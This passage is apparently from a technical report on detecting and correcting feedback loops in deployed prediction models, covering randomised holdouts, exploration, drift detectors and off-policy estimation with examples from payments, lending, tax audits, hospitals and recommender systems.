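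The test recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though the simulated rules did not exactly fit the test's assumptions. This is good evidence that small amounts of noise can reveal feedback in realistic data. Because the researchers had added the feedback themselves, the result does not show whether the search engine had a feedback loop of its own.

The test can miss a loop that runs through retraining. Suppose noise moves a pump into the top fifty and a technician repairs it. The repair changes that pump's label, but the next version of the model learns from all 2,000 pumps, so the effect spreads to every pump with similar readings. Comparing each pump's noise with its own next score might then show almost nothing. The company could instead compare the noise with whether the pump failed in the following 30 days, though the noise has an effect only if it moves a pump across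 the cutoff.

### Estimating feedback from three versions

Hardt shows that a team can sometimes measure feedback without any experiment, from three successive versions of a model. In the equations for retraining, each change in the prediction is β/(1 + δ) times the previous change, where δ is the regularisation penalty. So

β = (1 + δ) × (third version − second version)/(second version − first version).

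In the video example, there is no penalty and the first three predictions are 1, 1.5 and 1.75 minutes, so β = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The part of the watch time that does not depend on the model is 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 minute. The team can calculate the stable prediction, 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 minutes, without waiting for later versions to reach it.

The calculation assumes that nothing else changes between versions. If the three predictions rose from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 only because the audience was growing fonder of the video, the formula would still give 0.5, although the true coefficient would be zero. Smaller changes also distort the result. Suppose the coefficient is 0.5, but the model-independent watch time rises from 1 to 1.1 minutes between the first and second rounds. The third version then predicts 1.85 minutes, and the formula gives 0.7.

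Hardt acknowledges that the method fails in a changing environment unless one can restrict how the environment changes. Limited data are also a problem, because by the sixth retraining the prediction moves by less than 0.02 minutes, and sampling error could easily be larger than the change the formula relies on. The method is therefore most useful soon after launch, in a process that is otherwise steady.

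### Detectors for drift that the model causes

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces a detector called CheckerBoard, which replaces some of the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. For loan applications, it might divide applicants into bands by income and predict repayment in every other band, regardless of whether those applicants are likely to repay. After a set number of cases, it swaps which bands get the favourable prediction. If a favourable prediction encourages similar people to apply, applications should grow in the bands that currently receive one. The detector looks for this growth by comparing the start and end of each trial period.

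The researchers tested the detection method on simulated feedback. When there was no feedback, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, although they had set the significance level at 1%. On data sets about drinking water and loans, it detected all but the weakest feedback almost every time. It failed completely on credit card data in which only 0.172% of payments were fraudulent.

They also tried two standard drift detectors. DDM, which raises an alarm when a model's error increases, missed the feedback in every test, because feedback can reduce the error. ADWIN, which monitors the features, did better than CheckerBoard at all but the weakest feedback when the model in use was itself causing drift. But ADWIN reacts to drift from any source, so its alarm would not show whether the model was responsible.

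CheckerBoard worked less well when a live model made many of the predictions and had already brought the data close to a stable point. Data at a stable point no longer drift, so a drift detector cannot detect the feedback. In the video example, the prediction and the watch time would both stay at 2 minutes, even though the model was still doubling the watch time. A test that compared the noise with watch time would still give a coefficient of 0.5.

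Gower-Winter and Krempl's newer test doesn't depend on drift. It assigns positive and negative predictions at random and compares the outcomes of the two groups, which a team can do before it has trained a model. If the outcome rates are a and b, they estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × (a + b)(2 − a − b)/(2(a − b)²).

Distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 60% requires about 190 cases per group, while distinguishing 10% from 11% requires about 7,200. These estimates are low, because at these sizes an average result only just reaches significance, so a test would miss the difference about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take roughly twice as many cases.

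The researchers applied the test to real data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had shown recommended items in random positions on its page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, position had a significant effect on clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. The test detected the men's effect in only 9% of samples of 10,000 and 52% of samples of 100,000, because the effect was tiny and clicks were rare. In the women's data, it reported an effect in at most about 4% of samples.

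This is rare evidence from real users, although a position on a page is only a stand-in for a prediction. The test can also miss feedback that raises the outcome for some people and lowers it for others, because the effects may cancel out. The test would often be unethical in medicine, where a random prediction could lead a doctor to withhold treatment.

### Monitoring when doctors act on predictions

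A hospital can check for drift without giving random predictions by looking at patients who received only standard care, since no extra treatment has altered their outcomes. But if doctors trust the model, few of these patients have high predicted risks.

*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares patients with the same predicted risk. Among untreated patients with a prediction of 30%, for example, about 30% should have the outcome. A CUSUM chart adds up the departures from the expected rates. This works if doctors choose whom to treat based on the prediction alone. It also works if they use other information, as long as the resulting distortion stays the same over time. If doctors always treat the sicker patients, only 20% of the untreated ones might have the outcome, but a later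 rise to 25% would still reveal a change.

In simulations, the chart generally took longer to detect a worsening model when clinicians trusted the model more. An alternative method gave extra weight to untreated patients who had been likely to get treatment. When trust was high, it never detected the problem, even though the researchers had given it the exact treatment probabilities. Ansari and colleagues object that the CUSUM method becomes weaker as the bias from treatment gets worse, and that it shows only that performance has changed, not by how much.

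Feng and colleagues also tested the chart on 2,434 records from a San Francisco hospital, with a model that predicted nausea after surgery. They started monitoring in December 2019, and the alarm went off in late 2020. The hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed both which patients had surgery and how healthy they were. It wasn't possible to tell from the alarm which of these changes had caused it. The hospital was not using the model at the time, so this tested the chart on drift in general rather than on feedback.

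A monitor that tracks the wrong figure can raise an alarm for the wrong reason. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulated a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, so that doctors can arrange follow-up appointments. When the model got worse for every patient, the monitor that ignored the effect of those appointments was the fastest to raise an alarm. This was partly due to bias, because the model's apparent precision had already dropped at launch. In other scenarios, the same monitor was one of the slowest.

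Assigning the appointments partly at random gave more patients an appointment. This sped up detection when the model had got worse at predicting outcomes for patients with an appointment, but slowed it when the problem affected those without one, because there were fewer of them.

### What teams check

Surveys of monitoring practice offer only indirect evidence on how many teams look for feedback loops. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people who work with machine learning. Most preferred automated monitoring, but many still did some of it by hand. Respondents complained about difficult set-up, choosing alarm thresholds and fatigue from too many alerts. The paper cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in use had no monitoring and that the rest mainly had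 checks on inputs and outputs. If so, randomised tests for feedback are probably rare.

There is little evidence that monitoring tools work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use.

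Another survey, *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025), found that user feedback was the most common way of discovering that a model had gone wrong. Users can report a crash or an absurd answer, but their feedback is much less likely to reveal a feedback loop, because they have no reason to complain about a pump that didn't fail or a house that sold for the estimated price.

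## Randomised holdouts and exploration

The most reliable tests for a feedback loop change some of a model's decisions at random. Random decisions can also repair the training data, because they produce outcomes that the model did not influence. A holdout is a randomly chosen share of cases in which nobody acts on the model's output. It differs from a validation set, whose rows engineers usually pick after the model has affected the outcomes.

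In the earlier example of a thousand pumps, technicians overhauled all 200 flagged pumps, so the log couldn't show that 40% of them would have failed. Suppose the planner instead leaves a random 20 of the 200 alone for the month, and eight of them fail. Because chance picked these 20, they are on average in the same condition as the other 180, and the engineers can use them to represent all 200. (They have to leave the 180 overhauled pumps out of the training data. If they label those pumps healthy, the recorded failure rate at high vibration is only 4%.)

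If eight of 20 pumps fail, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from 19% to 64%. This estimate is imprecise, but the whole interval is far above the 2.5% for the other pumps, so the next model would still rank high-vibration pumps as the most dangerous. After six months, with 48 failures among 120 pumps, the interval narrows to between 31% and 49%. The holdout also allows eight breakdowns a month that overhauls would have prevented.

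A holdout shows the risk without the model, not the risk without any care. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. A woman in the holdout would get no score at her first scan, but her doctor could still prescribe aspirin for other reasons. Women who got a score but no aspirin cannot adequately replace the holdout, because their doctors saw the score and chose not to treat them.

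### Ways to randomise

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing holdout | The same cases go without the model for a long period | The whole cost falls on those cases |
| Occasional random actions | Each decision has a small chance of going against the model | A later decision can undo the experiment |
| Randomisation near the threshold | Only borderline cases enter a lottery | It gives no direct evidence about extreme cases |
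| Bandit algorithm | An algorithm chooses how much to explore | The data may be hard to use for other purposes |

The right design depends partly on how long an outcome takes to appear. The pump company's planner makes a new list every Monday, but the label covers 30 days. If each flagged pump had a 5% chance of being skipped each week, a pump that missed its visit one Monday would almost certainly get one the next. Hardly any pumps would go 30 days without a visit, so the company would have to hold out each chosen pump for the full 30 days. A payment company doesn't have this problem, because it decides on each payment only once.

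The simplest bandit rule, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Optimistic rules instead add a bonus to the predicted reward of uncertain actions. In the earlier music example, the current song had a click rate of 5%, and the model predicted 3% for a new song that 8% of listeners would click on. If the prediction could easily be wrong by four points, an optimistic rule scores the new song at 7% and shows it. The clicks then correct the estimate. If the true rate had been 3%, the bonus would have shrunk as data came in, and the service would have gone back to the old song.

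But a purely optimistic rule doesn't choose songs at random. A song that ranks too low has no chance of appearing, so engineers can't treat the songs that did appear as a random sample of the catalogue.

### How many cases to hold out

Suppose 2% of the pumps in a large fleet would fail within 30 days without the model. The company randomly holds out 1,000 pumps, 100 of which the model would have flagged for overhaul. About 20 of the 1,000 fail, and overhauls would have prevented 16 of those failures. A failure costs $10,000 and an overhaul $500, so the holdout costs $160,000 in extra failures and saves $50,000 in overhauls.

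| Pumps held out | Expected failures | 95% range for the failure rate | Net cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.2% to 3.1% | $110,000 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 1.6% to 2.5% | $440,000 |
| 16,000 | 320 | 1.8% to 2.2% | $1,760,000 |

Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many pumps and costs four times as much. But even the smallest holdout would be enough to show that the alarms work, because 1,000 similar pumps with alarms in use would have only about four failures. That holdout would not reliably detect the benefit of a weaker alarm that prevented four out of 20 failures.

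All of the cost comes from the 100 flagged pumps, since the planner wouldn't have sent anyone to the other 900. The company could therefore hold out only flagged pumps and take the remaining labels from the rest of the fleet. If a failure cost $1,000 instead of $10,000, the holdout would save $34,000, so the alarms wouldn't be worth acting on, and the company might never learn this without some kind of holdout.

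Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues treat the size of a holdout as a trade-off between its members and everyone who later uses the updated model. If n of N people are in the holdout, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the average cost for a person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person scored by a model trained on n holdout cases. More cases make a better model, so k₂ falls as n grows, but more and more slowly.

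For example, let k₁ be $100 and k₂(n) be $60 + $40,000/n. A model trained on fewer than 1,000 cases would then do more harm than good. With 100,000 people, the best holdout has 10,000 members, and the total cost is $6.76 million, compared with $10 million if nobody had a score. Halving or doubling the holdout raises the cost by only 3%, so the company doesn't need to get the size exactly right.

| People in total | Best holdout | Share of the total |
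| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 1,414 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 3,162 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 1% |

Holdouts are therefore much easier to justify in a national programme than in a single hospital. With 2,000 people and these costs, even the best holdout saves only 3% compared with having no model.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that, with well-chosen holdouts and update times, the extra loss from imperfect scores grows more slowly than the population. If an organisation never updates its model, or retrains it on outcomes the model has altered, that loss grows at least in proportion to the population. The proof assumes that the true risks keep drifting and that a score's benefit depends directly on its accuracy.

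### Payments, loans and advertisements

Stripe, which processes online payments, faced this problem with a model that blocks suspected fraud. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat reports that engineers retrained the model after a year with the same method and amount of data, but the new version did much worse than the original. Fraudsters had changed their behaviour, but Manapat attributes most of the decline to the first model having blocked the payments needed to train the second.

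The simplest remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments the model would have blocked. Manapat illustrates this with invented numbers. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above the threshold and 5,000 of those go through, of which 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. The full 100,000 therefore contain about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds score below the threshold, so the model catches 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. By the same estimate, blocking all 100,000 payments would stop 20,000 legitimate ones.

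A refined version lets through many payments just above the threshold and very few with the highest scores. This spends a fixed fraud budget, $10,000 a month in Manapat's example, on the payments the model is least certain about. But if only one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments goes through, that payment has to represent all 10,000. Stripe's estimates over a rolling 90-day window jumped whenever such a payment entered or left it.

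Stripe's *How we built it* reports that the company's fraud system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. A company can't calculate this figure from ordinary payment records, so it has to let some suspicious payments through or get labels for them from another source.

First Macro Bank in the Philippines used a lottery for borderline loan applicants in 2006 and 2007, as Karlan and Zinman, in *Microcredit in Theory and Practice*, describe. Its software scored applicants from 0 to 100:

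| Score | Decision | Applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 30 | Refuse | 166 |
| 31 to 45 | Approve with 60% probability | 1,601 for both lottery bands together |
| 46 to 59 | Approve with 85% probability | |
| 60 to 100 | Approve | 391 |

The bank eventually wrote off 7.4% of the loans in the study, and the results helped it revise its scoring model. The lottery covered 74% of applicants, so "borderline" can be a wide category. But the bank learned nothing about repayment by applicants with scores below 31. Staff also checked each application after the lottery, and 351 of the 1,272 approved applicants never got a loan because the checks changed the decision or they withdrew. As a result, the group whose repayments the bank observed was not entirely random.

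Monedo made some loans at random, including to applicants with the worst scores. These random loans made up about 3% of the 59,593 applications described in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). Based on the default rates that Kozodoi and colleagues report, about 530 more of them went bad than if Monedo had made the same number of loans in its usual way. This is a large cost for one data set, although a lender can reduce it by lending smaller amounts at random.

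Exploration does much less harm in advertising, where each decision matters little. Microsoft's search engine Bing requires an ad to reach a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above the search results. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, multiplied the reserve by a random number on each page, usually between 0.52 and 1.74. They used 22 million pages from five weeks to estimate what would have happened with other reserves. Results from a separate group of pages with reserves about 18% lower closely matched their estimates. The randomised pages showed slightly more ads above the results than ordinary pages did, with no significant difference in clicks or revenue.

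This is strong field evidence that a large platform can explore with little loss, at least in the short run. The estimates became much less certain outside the range of reserves Bing had tried, and they assumed that users and advertisers would not react to the change.

### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has one of the longest-running programmes of this kind. Its National Research Program audits a random sample of tax returns, weighted by type of taxpayer, and examines them almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to train the score that helps it select returns for ordinary audits. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study by university and IRS researchers, the IRS keeps the results of those ordinary audits out of the score's training data, so the score isn't trained on returns it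 helped select.

The sample has shrunk considerably, according to GAO's *Tax Gap*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office:

| Tax year | Returns in the sample |
| --- | --- |
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2007 to 2014 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2018 | 4,000 |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000, of which 2,500 target returns likely to owe much more tax |

The IRS has used machine learning to choose some of these returns since 2019 and all of them since 2020. To choose 1,500 returns a year, it groups returns by how much they might reveal about new kinds of misreporting, then picks at random within each group. This explores uncertain cases, as a bandit algorithm would, but still selects returns at random. All else being equal, estimates from 1,500 returns are about three times as uncertain as estimates from 14,000. The IRS is considering adding data from ordinary audits to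 make up for the smaller sample, which could bring back the selection bias that random audits avoid.

Newer IRS models look for unusual patterns in current returns and don't train on audit results. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), recommends using those results to refine the models. It suggests, for example, that a model stop recommending an issue that consistently yields no extra tax. This would save work but could create a feedback loop. If taxpayers later began to abuse that issue, examiners would rarely look at it, and only random audits would be likely to reveal the change.

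TIGTA also found that the IRS had no adequate process for showing whether its new models work better than the old methods. Later updates to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) say that, as of May 2025, competing priorities had halted work on a process for validating the models that choose the research sample. By the time of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS research division had lost 63 employees who had worked on AI.

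Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both collect tax and measure how much people underpay. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and let several algorithms choose among them. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in a lot of money but gave badly biased estimates of underpayment across the population. Even a little random exploration greatly reduced the bias. An optimistic rule audited more high earners, whose returns were harder to predict, without collecting more tax.

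The researchers' own method groups tax returns by predicted underpayment, gives the higher groups a greater chance of selection and draws at random within each group. It raised about as much money as the alternatives and removed the bias, but its estimates varied more. These results come from replaying past audits, so they don't account for people filing differently when the audit rule changes.

### When nobody may go untreated

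A company may not leave a cracked turbine running, or a hospital leave a septic patient untreated, just to improve a training set. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that holdouts are unacceptable in some cases like these. If even one person must not go without a score, k₁ is infinite and no holdout is small enough. In other cases, they argue, refusing to use a holdout can be less ethical than using one, because a model that learns from altered outcomes then gives everyone worse scores.

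That argument is persuasive for minor conditions such as tooth decay, one of their examples, but much weaker for septic shock. If an alert halves a 2% risk, withholding it from 1,000 patients means ten additional cases of shock, and the patients who suffer them are not the ones who benefit from the next version of the model. There are several ways to get some of the evidence at less risk.

A company can randomise inspections without randomising repairs by opening a random sample of unflagged machines and repairing every fault it finds. In the example of a thousand pumps, 20 of the 800 unflagged pumps would fail. Opening a random 200 of the 800 would find about five of those 20 if the faults were visible. Random tax audits work the same way, because an examiner who finds unpaid tax can collect it. However, random audits burden compliant taxpayers, and opening sound machines takes time. Random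 inspections also can't show when a repaired machine would have failed.

A hospital could ask two doctors about each patient and randomise the treatment only when they disagree, so that every patient gets a treatment one of the doctors recommended. This would produce good evidence about borderline patients. But if both doctors would treat everyone with a predicted risk above 40%, the data would still contain no untreated patients above that level, where successful alerts distort the records most.

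**Staggered rollouts.** A hospital rarely has enough staff to introduce an alert everywhere at once, so it can choose the order of the wards at random. If it adds one of 12 wards each month, the wards still waiting provide 66 ward-months of data without the alert. With 500 patients per ward each month and a 2% event rate, that is 33,000 patients and 660 events. Nobody loses an alert that the hospital could otherwise have provided. But the evidence stops accumulating once the last ward joins, and it goes out of date. If the hospital staggers a later version, it can compare that version only with the previous one, not with having no alert.

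**Accidental variation** arises when software breaks down or crews run out of time, so some flagged cases don't get the intended action. These accidents are useful only if they are unrelated to how the cases would have turned out. If a hospital's alert system tends to crash on the busiest nights, the patients it misses also get slower care, which may affect their outcomes. Accidents may also be too rare. A hospital with 100 high-risk patients a month and an alert that is down 1% of the time would have about 12 patients a year who missed an alert.

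Consent is a separate problem. First Macro Bank told neither applicants nor loan officers that chance affected its decisions. Applicants approved by chance didn't clearly benefit, since their reported well-being was slightly lower on average about a year later. Hiding random assignment from patients would be much harder to defend.

### When one case affects another

A holdout works only if its members are unaffected by what happens to everyone else. Statisticians use the term interference for cases where one case's treatment changes another's outcome. For example, if a holdout pump shares a load with a pump outside the holdout and fails, the other pump has to work harder and may fail too.

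The earlier two-road example shows how misleading this can be. Without the app, 1,000 drivers split evenly between the roads and take 17.5 minutes on average. Suppose the company gives the app to a random 250 of them. They all choose road A and take 16.25 minutes, while the other drivers still average 17.5. In this experiment, the app appears to save 1.25 minutes per trip. But if all 1,000 drivers get it, road A fills up and the average returns to 17.5 minutes.

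Randomising slightly larger units is sometimes enough. A fraudster whose card fails may try it ten more times, so Manapat recommends allowing or blocking a whole payment session together. Doctors who learn which patients the score usually flags may apply that knowledge to patients without a score, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some staff only to holdout patients and others only to the rest. In an ad auction, advertisers compete with one another, and Bottou and colleagues thought it was probably impossible to control for both users and advertisers at once.

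Experiments on roads and power grids usually need to randomise much larger units, such as whole cities or days, as in Google's experiment with two alternating routing algorithms. This limits the sample size, which then depends mainly on the number of days or cities, even if millions of people use the app. If a city's average trip time typically varies by one minute from day to day, 50 days with each algorithm give a standard error of 0.2 minutes for the difference. Detecting a saving of 0.3 minutes four times out of five would take about 350 days in total in one city.

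The periods also have to be long enough for the effects of one version to fade before the next begins. Alternating days would be useless for the pump company, because a pump that technicians repair on Monday is still in good condition on Tuesday. The company could randomise whole sites instead, if they don't share pumps or technicians. The Texas grid can't easily randomise regions, because a customer who switches off in Houston changes the peak for the whole system. It would have to randomise periods, but the transmission charge depends on only one peak in each of four months, so a summer would provide just four observations.

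Even these designs don't measure the effect of retraining if engineers train both versions on the pooled data. To measure the loop, a company would have to give each group of regions its own model, train that model only on the group's data, and keep the groups separate through several rounds of retraining.

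## Logged probabilities and off-policy correction

A company that makes some decisions at random can learn much more from them if it also records the probability of each one, called its propensity. Engineers can then use decisions made under one rule to estimate how a different rule would have performed. Researchers call this off-policy estimation, where a "policy" is a decision rule. Engineers can also use propensities to correct the data for retraining a model.

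### What to record

Microsoft's Decision Service is a system for making and learning from such decisions. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe how it chose the top article on the MSN news page. For every decision, it stored the first four of these items immediately and added the outcome later:

| Item | On the news page | Why the timing matters |
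| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | The reader's location and past clicks | Other software may update the past clicks before training |
| Action | The article the algorithm chose | An editor may replace it afterwards |
| Propensity | The probability of choosing that article | It changes with every new version of the model |
| Model version | An identifier for the model in use | Without it, engineers can't reproduce the decision |
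| Outcome | Whether the reader clicked within 10 minutes | Some clicks arrive later than others |

Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect of errors in these records. They introduced an error into MSN's training data, trained a new rule, and compared its estimated click rate on the faulty data with its estimate on correct test data. With no error, the two estimates always agreed to within 5%. When the researchers overwrote 10% of the actions, as editors sometimes do, but kept the old propensities, the estimates differed by a factor of three.

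If the algorithm had a 1% chance of choosing an article that an editor then locked at the top of the page, the log would record a propensity of 1%, and the correction would count each click on the article as 100 clicks. The true probability of showing it was 100%, so each click should count once.

Engineers who didn't log propensities can try to reconstruct them. They could rerun the old model if they have its exact inputs and settings, and every rule that other software applied afterwards. Otherwise they have to fit a second model that predicts which action the system would have taken, and that model can't account for reasons missing from the data.

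*Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) showed that off-policy correction can work even for a system that never chose at random, if it used a sequence of fixed rules. If one version always showed article A to a certain kind of reader and the next always showed B, engineers can treat the choice between A and B over the whole period as random. But if A ran in the morning and B in the evening, the difference in clicks may come from the time of day.

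### Inverse propensity weighting

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and takes action B with a probability of 0.1 in each. It takes B 100 times, and 20 of those cases succeed. To estimate the success rate if it had always taken B, let each B case represent ten cases:

20/0.1/1,000 = 0.20.

If the log wrongly gives the propensity as 0.2, each B case represents only five, and the estimate is 0.10, half the correct value.

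For a new rule π, the general formula is

V = (1/n) Σ 1{π(xᵢ) = aᵢ} rᵢ/pᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the context of case i, aᵢ the action taken, rᵢ the outcome and pᵢ the propensity. The term 1{…} is 1 if the new rule would have taken the same action and 0 otherwise.

This estimate is unbiased, which means it is right on average. In each case, the old system has some probability p, the propensity, of taking the action that the new rule would choose. If it takes that action, the case contributes r/p to the sum, where r is the outcome. Otherwise the case contributes nothing. Its average contribution is p × r/p + (1 − p) × 0 = r, which is the outcome under the new rule, as long as p isn't zero. If the new rule also chooses at random, the weight is the new rule's probability of the action divided by the old system's.

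When the propensity is the same in every case, one could divide 20 by 100. The weights matter when the system takes an action more often in some cases than in others. Suppose 500 of the cases are easy and 500 are hard. The system takes B in 90% of the easy cases, where it succeeds 30% of the time, and in 10% of the hard ones, where it succeeds 10% of the time. B then succeeds in 135 of 450 easy cases and 5 of 50 hard ones, a raw success rate of 28%. The weighted estimate is (135/0.9 + 5/0.1)/1,000, or 20%, which is B's correct success rate across all 1,000 cases.

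The method works the same way whichever new rule the engineers have in mind, so they can use one log to compare many rules. According to Agarwal and colleagues, comparing a billion rules takes only about as much data as 21 ordinary A/B tests, in which a company tries each rule on separate users. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to set the propensities in advance so that later estimates are as accurate as possible.

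### When a few cases dominate

Small propensities make the estimate unstable. If the system took B with probability 0.01, about ten of the 1,000 cases would be B cases, and each success among them would add ten percentage points to the estimate. With a true success rate of 20%, the standard error would be 14 points, compared with 4.4 points at a propensity of 0.1.

One remedy is clipping, which replaces any weight w above a limit c with the limit:

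w′ = min(w, c).

Clipping makes the estimate steadier but biases it, because the rarest cases no longer count in full.

Bottou and colleagues instead dropped records with very large weights and calculated how much the omission could change the estimate. If we drop the hard cases in the example, the estimate is 15% and the remaining weights average 0.5. The remaining records therefore cover only half of the new rule's decisions, and the true success rate could be anywhere from 15% to 65%. To narrow that range, the system would have to take B more often in hard cases.

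Self-normalised weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases:

V = Σwᵢrᵢ / Σwᵢ.

If the system took B 120 times instead of 100, with 24 successes, the plain estimate would be 24% and the self-normalised one 20%. Self-normalising introduces a small bias that disappears as the data grow. It also cancels an error that is the same in every case, such as recording 0.2 instead of 0.1 throughout. With that error, the weights add up to 500 instead of about 1,000, so comparing their sum with the number of cases is an easy way to check the log.

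Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that another correction does at least as well in large samples. It subtracts a constant b from every outcome before weighting and adds it back at the end:

V = b + (1/n) Σwᵢ(rᵢ − b).

The best b is the covariance of w and wr divided by the variance of w. Engineers have to estimate it from the data, which can introduce a small bias. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalised weights a convenient default for very small samples.

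Doubly robust estimation uses a second model, q, that predicts the outcome of each action. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, start from its predictions and use the weighted data to correct them:

V = (1/n) Σ [q(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + 1{π(xᵢ) = aᵢ}(rᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ))/pᵢ].

In the first example, suppose q predicts a 15% success rate for B in every case. It then predicts 15 successes in the 100 B cases, but there were 20, so the estimate is 0.15 + 5/0.1/1,000 = 0.20. If the log also wrongly gives the propensity as 0.2, the estimate is 0.175, which is still wrong but closer than the model's 0.15 or the 0.10 from the faulty weights alone. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the propensities are right. However, the method requires building a second model and offers little protection if both the model and the propensities are badly wrong.

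For the easy and hard cases, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error with 1,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain weights | 20% | 2.5 points |
| Weights clipped at 5 | 17.5% | 1.6 points |
| Self-normalised | About 20% | 2.5 points |
| Best constant b | 20% | 2.4 points |
| Doubly robust, with a perfect model | 20% | 2.4 points |

The last three methods barely help here, because most of the noise comes from luck in individual cases, which even a perfect model of success rates can't predict. They help more when outcomes are predictable. If B had a propensity of 0.1 and succeeded 90% of the time, self-normalising would cut the standard error from nine points to three. Clipping gives a smaller overall error than plain weights if there are fewer than about 600 cases. With more data, it adds more error through bias than it removes by reducing noise.

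### Weights in retraining

Engineers can use the same weights when they fit a model. Instead of minimising the average loss over the recorded cases, they minimise

(1/n) Σwᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where ℓ is the loss of model θ on case i and yᵢ is the label. In the pump company's holdout, a flagged pump had a 10% chance of going without an overhaul, and every unflagged pump went without one. The 20 flagged pumps in the holdout therefore get a weight of 10 and the 800 unflagged pumps a weight of 1. With eight failures among the first group and 20 among the second, the model trains on the equivalent of 1,000 pumps and 100 failures, which is the true rate without maintenance. Without the weights, the failure rate would be 28 in 820, or 3.4%. A flexible model that used vibration would learn the 40% risk of flagged pumps either way, but the weights protect a simpler one.

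Engineers can also skip the prediction and search directly for the decision rule with the highest weighted estimate. This search may find a rule that looks good only because of a few lucky cases with large weights. Bottou and colleagues therefore maximised the estimate that leaves out heavily weighted cases, so a rule got no credit for choices that the data hardly covered. They tuned Bing's ad auctions this way, using data from 12 million pages.

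*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation of training with and without weights. Ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old recommender shows the worst item most often and the best one least often. A new recommender trained on the unweighted data chooses each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old recommender showed it. It therefore shows the best item only 4.5% of the time, the same as the worst. With weights, it learns to show the best item every time.

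In this example, the unweighted loop eventually corrects itself. If each new recommender trained on unlimited data from the previous one, the best item's share would reach 46% after ten rounds and 78% after 20. This agrees with Hardt's result that retraining can slowly find the stable signal. Using the weights would avoid most of the delay.

### News articles and YouTube videos

At MSN, the Decision Service released a new model every five minutes. It chose an article at random for 33% of decisions and otherwise used its current best rule. With 30 articles to choose from, each would have had at least a 1.1% chance of being chosen, so no weight, which is the inverse of that chance, could exceed about 91.

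In a live test on MSN, a learning system raised the click rate in one part of the page by more than 25% over two weeks, compared with the order chosen by MSN's editors. The gain was 5.3% in another part, which got ten times as much traffic. MSN made the system its default for logged-in users in early 2016. The test compared the whole system with editors, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the off-policy correction weights.

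YouTube's experiments better isolate the effect of the weights. Chen and colleagues worked on a model that picks candidate videos from a catalogue of millions for a second model to rank. They couldn't log propensities because the training data came from several recommenders. They didn't control many of these, and some never chose at random. So they trained part of their neural network to predict which video this mixture would choose, and clipped the resulting weights at about 20.

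Their method also had to account for pages that show several videos. Ordinary weighted training puts nearly all the probability on the best video. The researchers multiplied each training step by K(1 − π)^(K − 1), where π is the probability of the video and K is roughly the number of videos on a page. With K = 16, this factor is almost 16 for a very unlikely video, 3.3 for one with a probability of 10% and less than 0.1 at 30%. Training therefore stops raising a video's probability once it is likely to appear, so other videos can gain probability too.

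| Change | Result in live tests |
| --- | --- |
| Train on some randomly varied recommendations | 0.07% more viewing time |
| Add the weights | 0.53% more videos viewed, with no significant change in viewing time |
| Adapt the weights to pages with several videos | 0.85% more viewing time, 0.16% fewer videos viewed |
| Raise the limit on weights from about 20 to about 148 | 0.52% less viewing time |

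*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against adding these effects together, because each improved version became the baseline for the next test.

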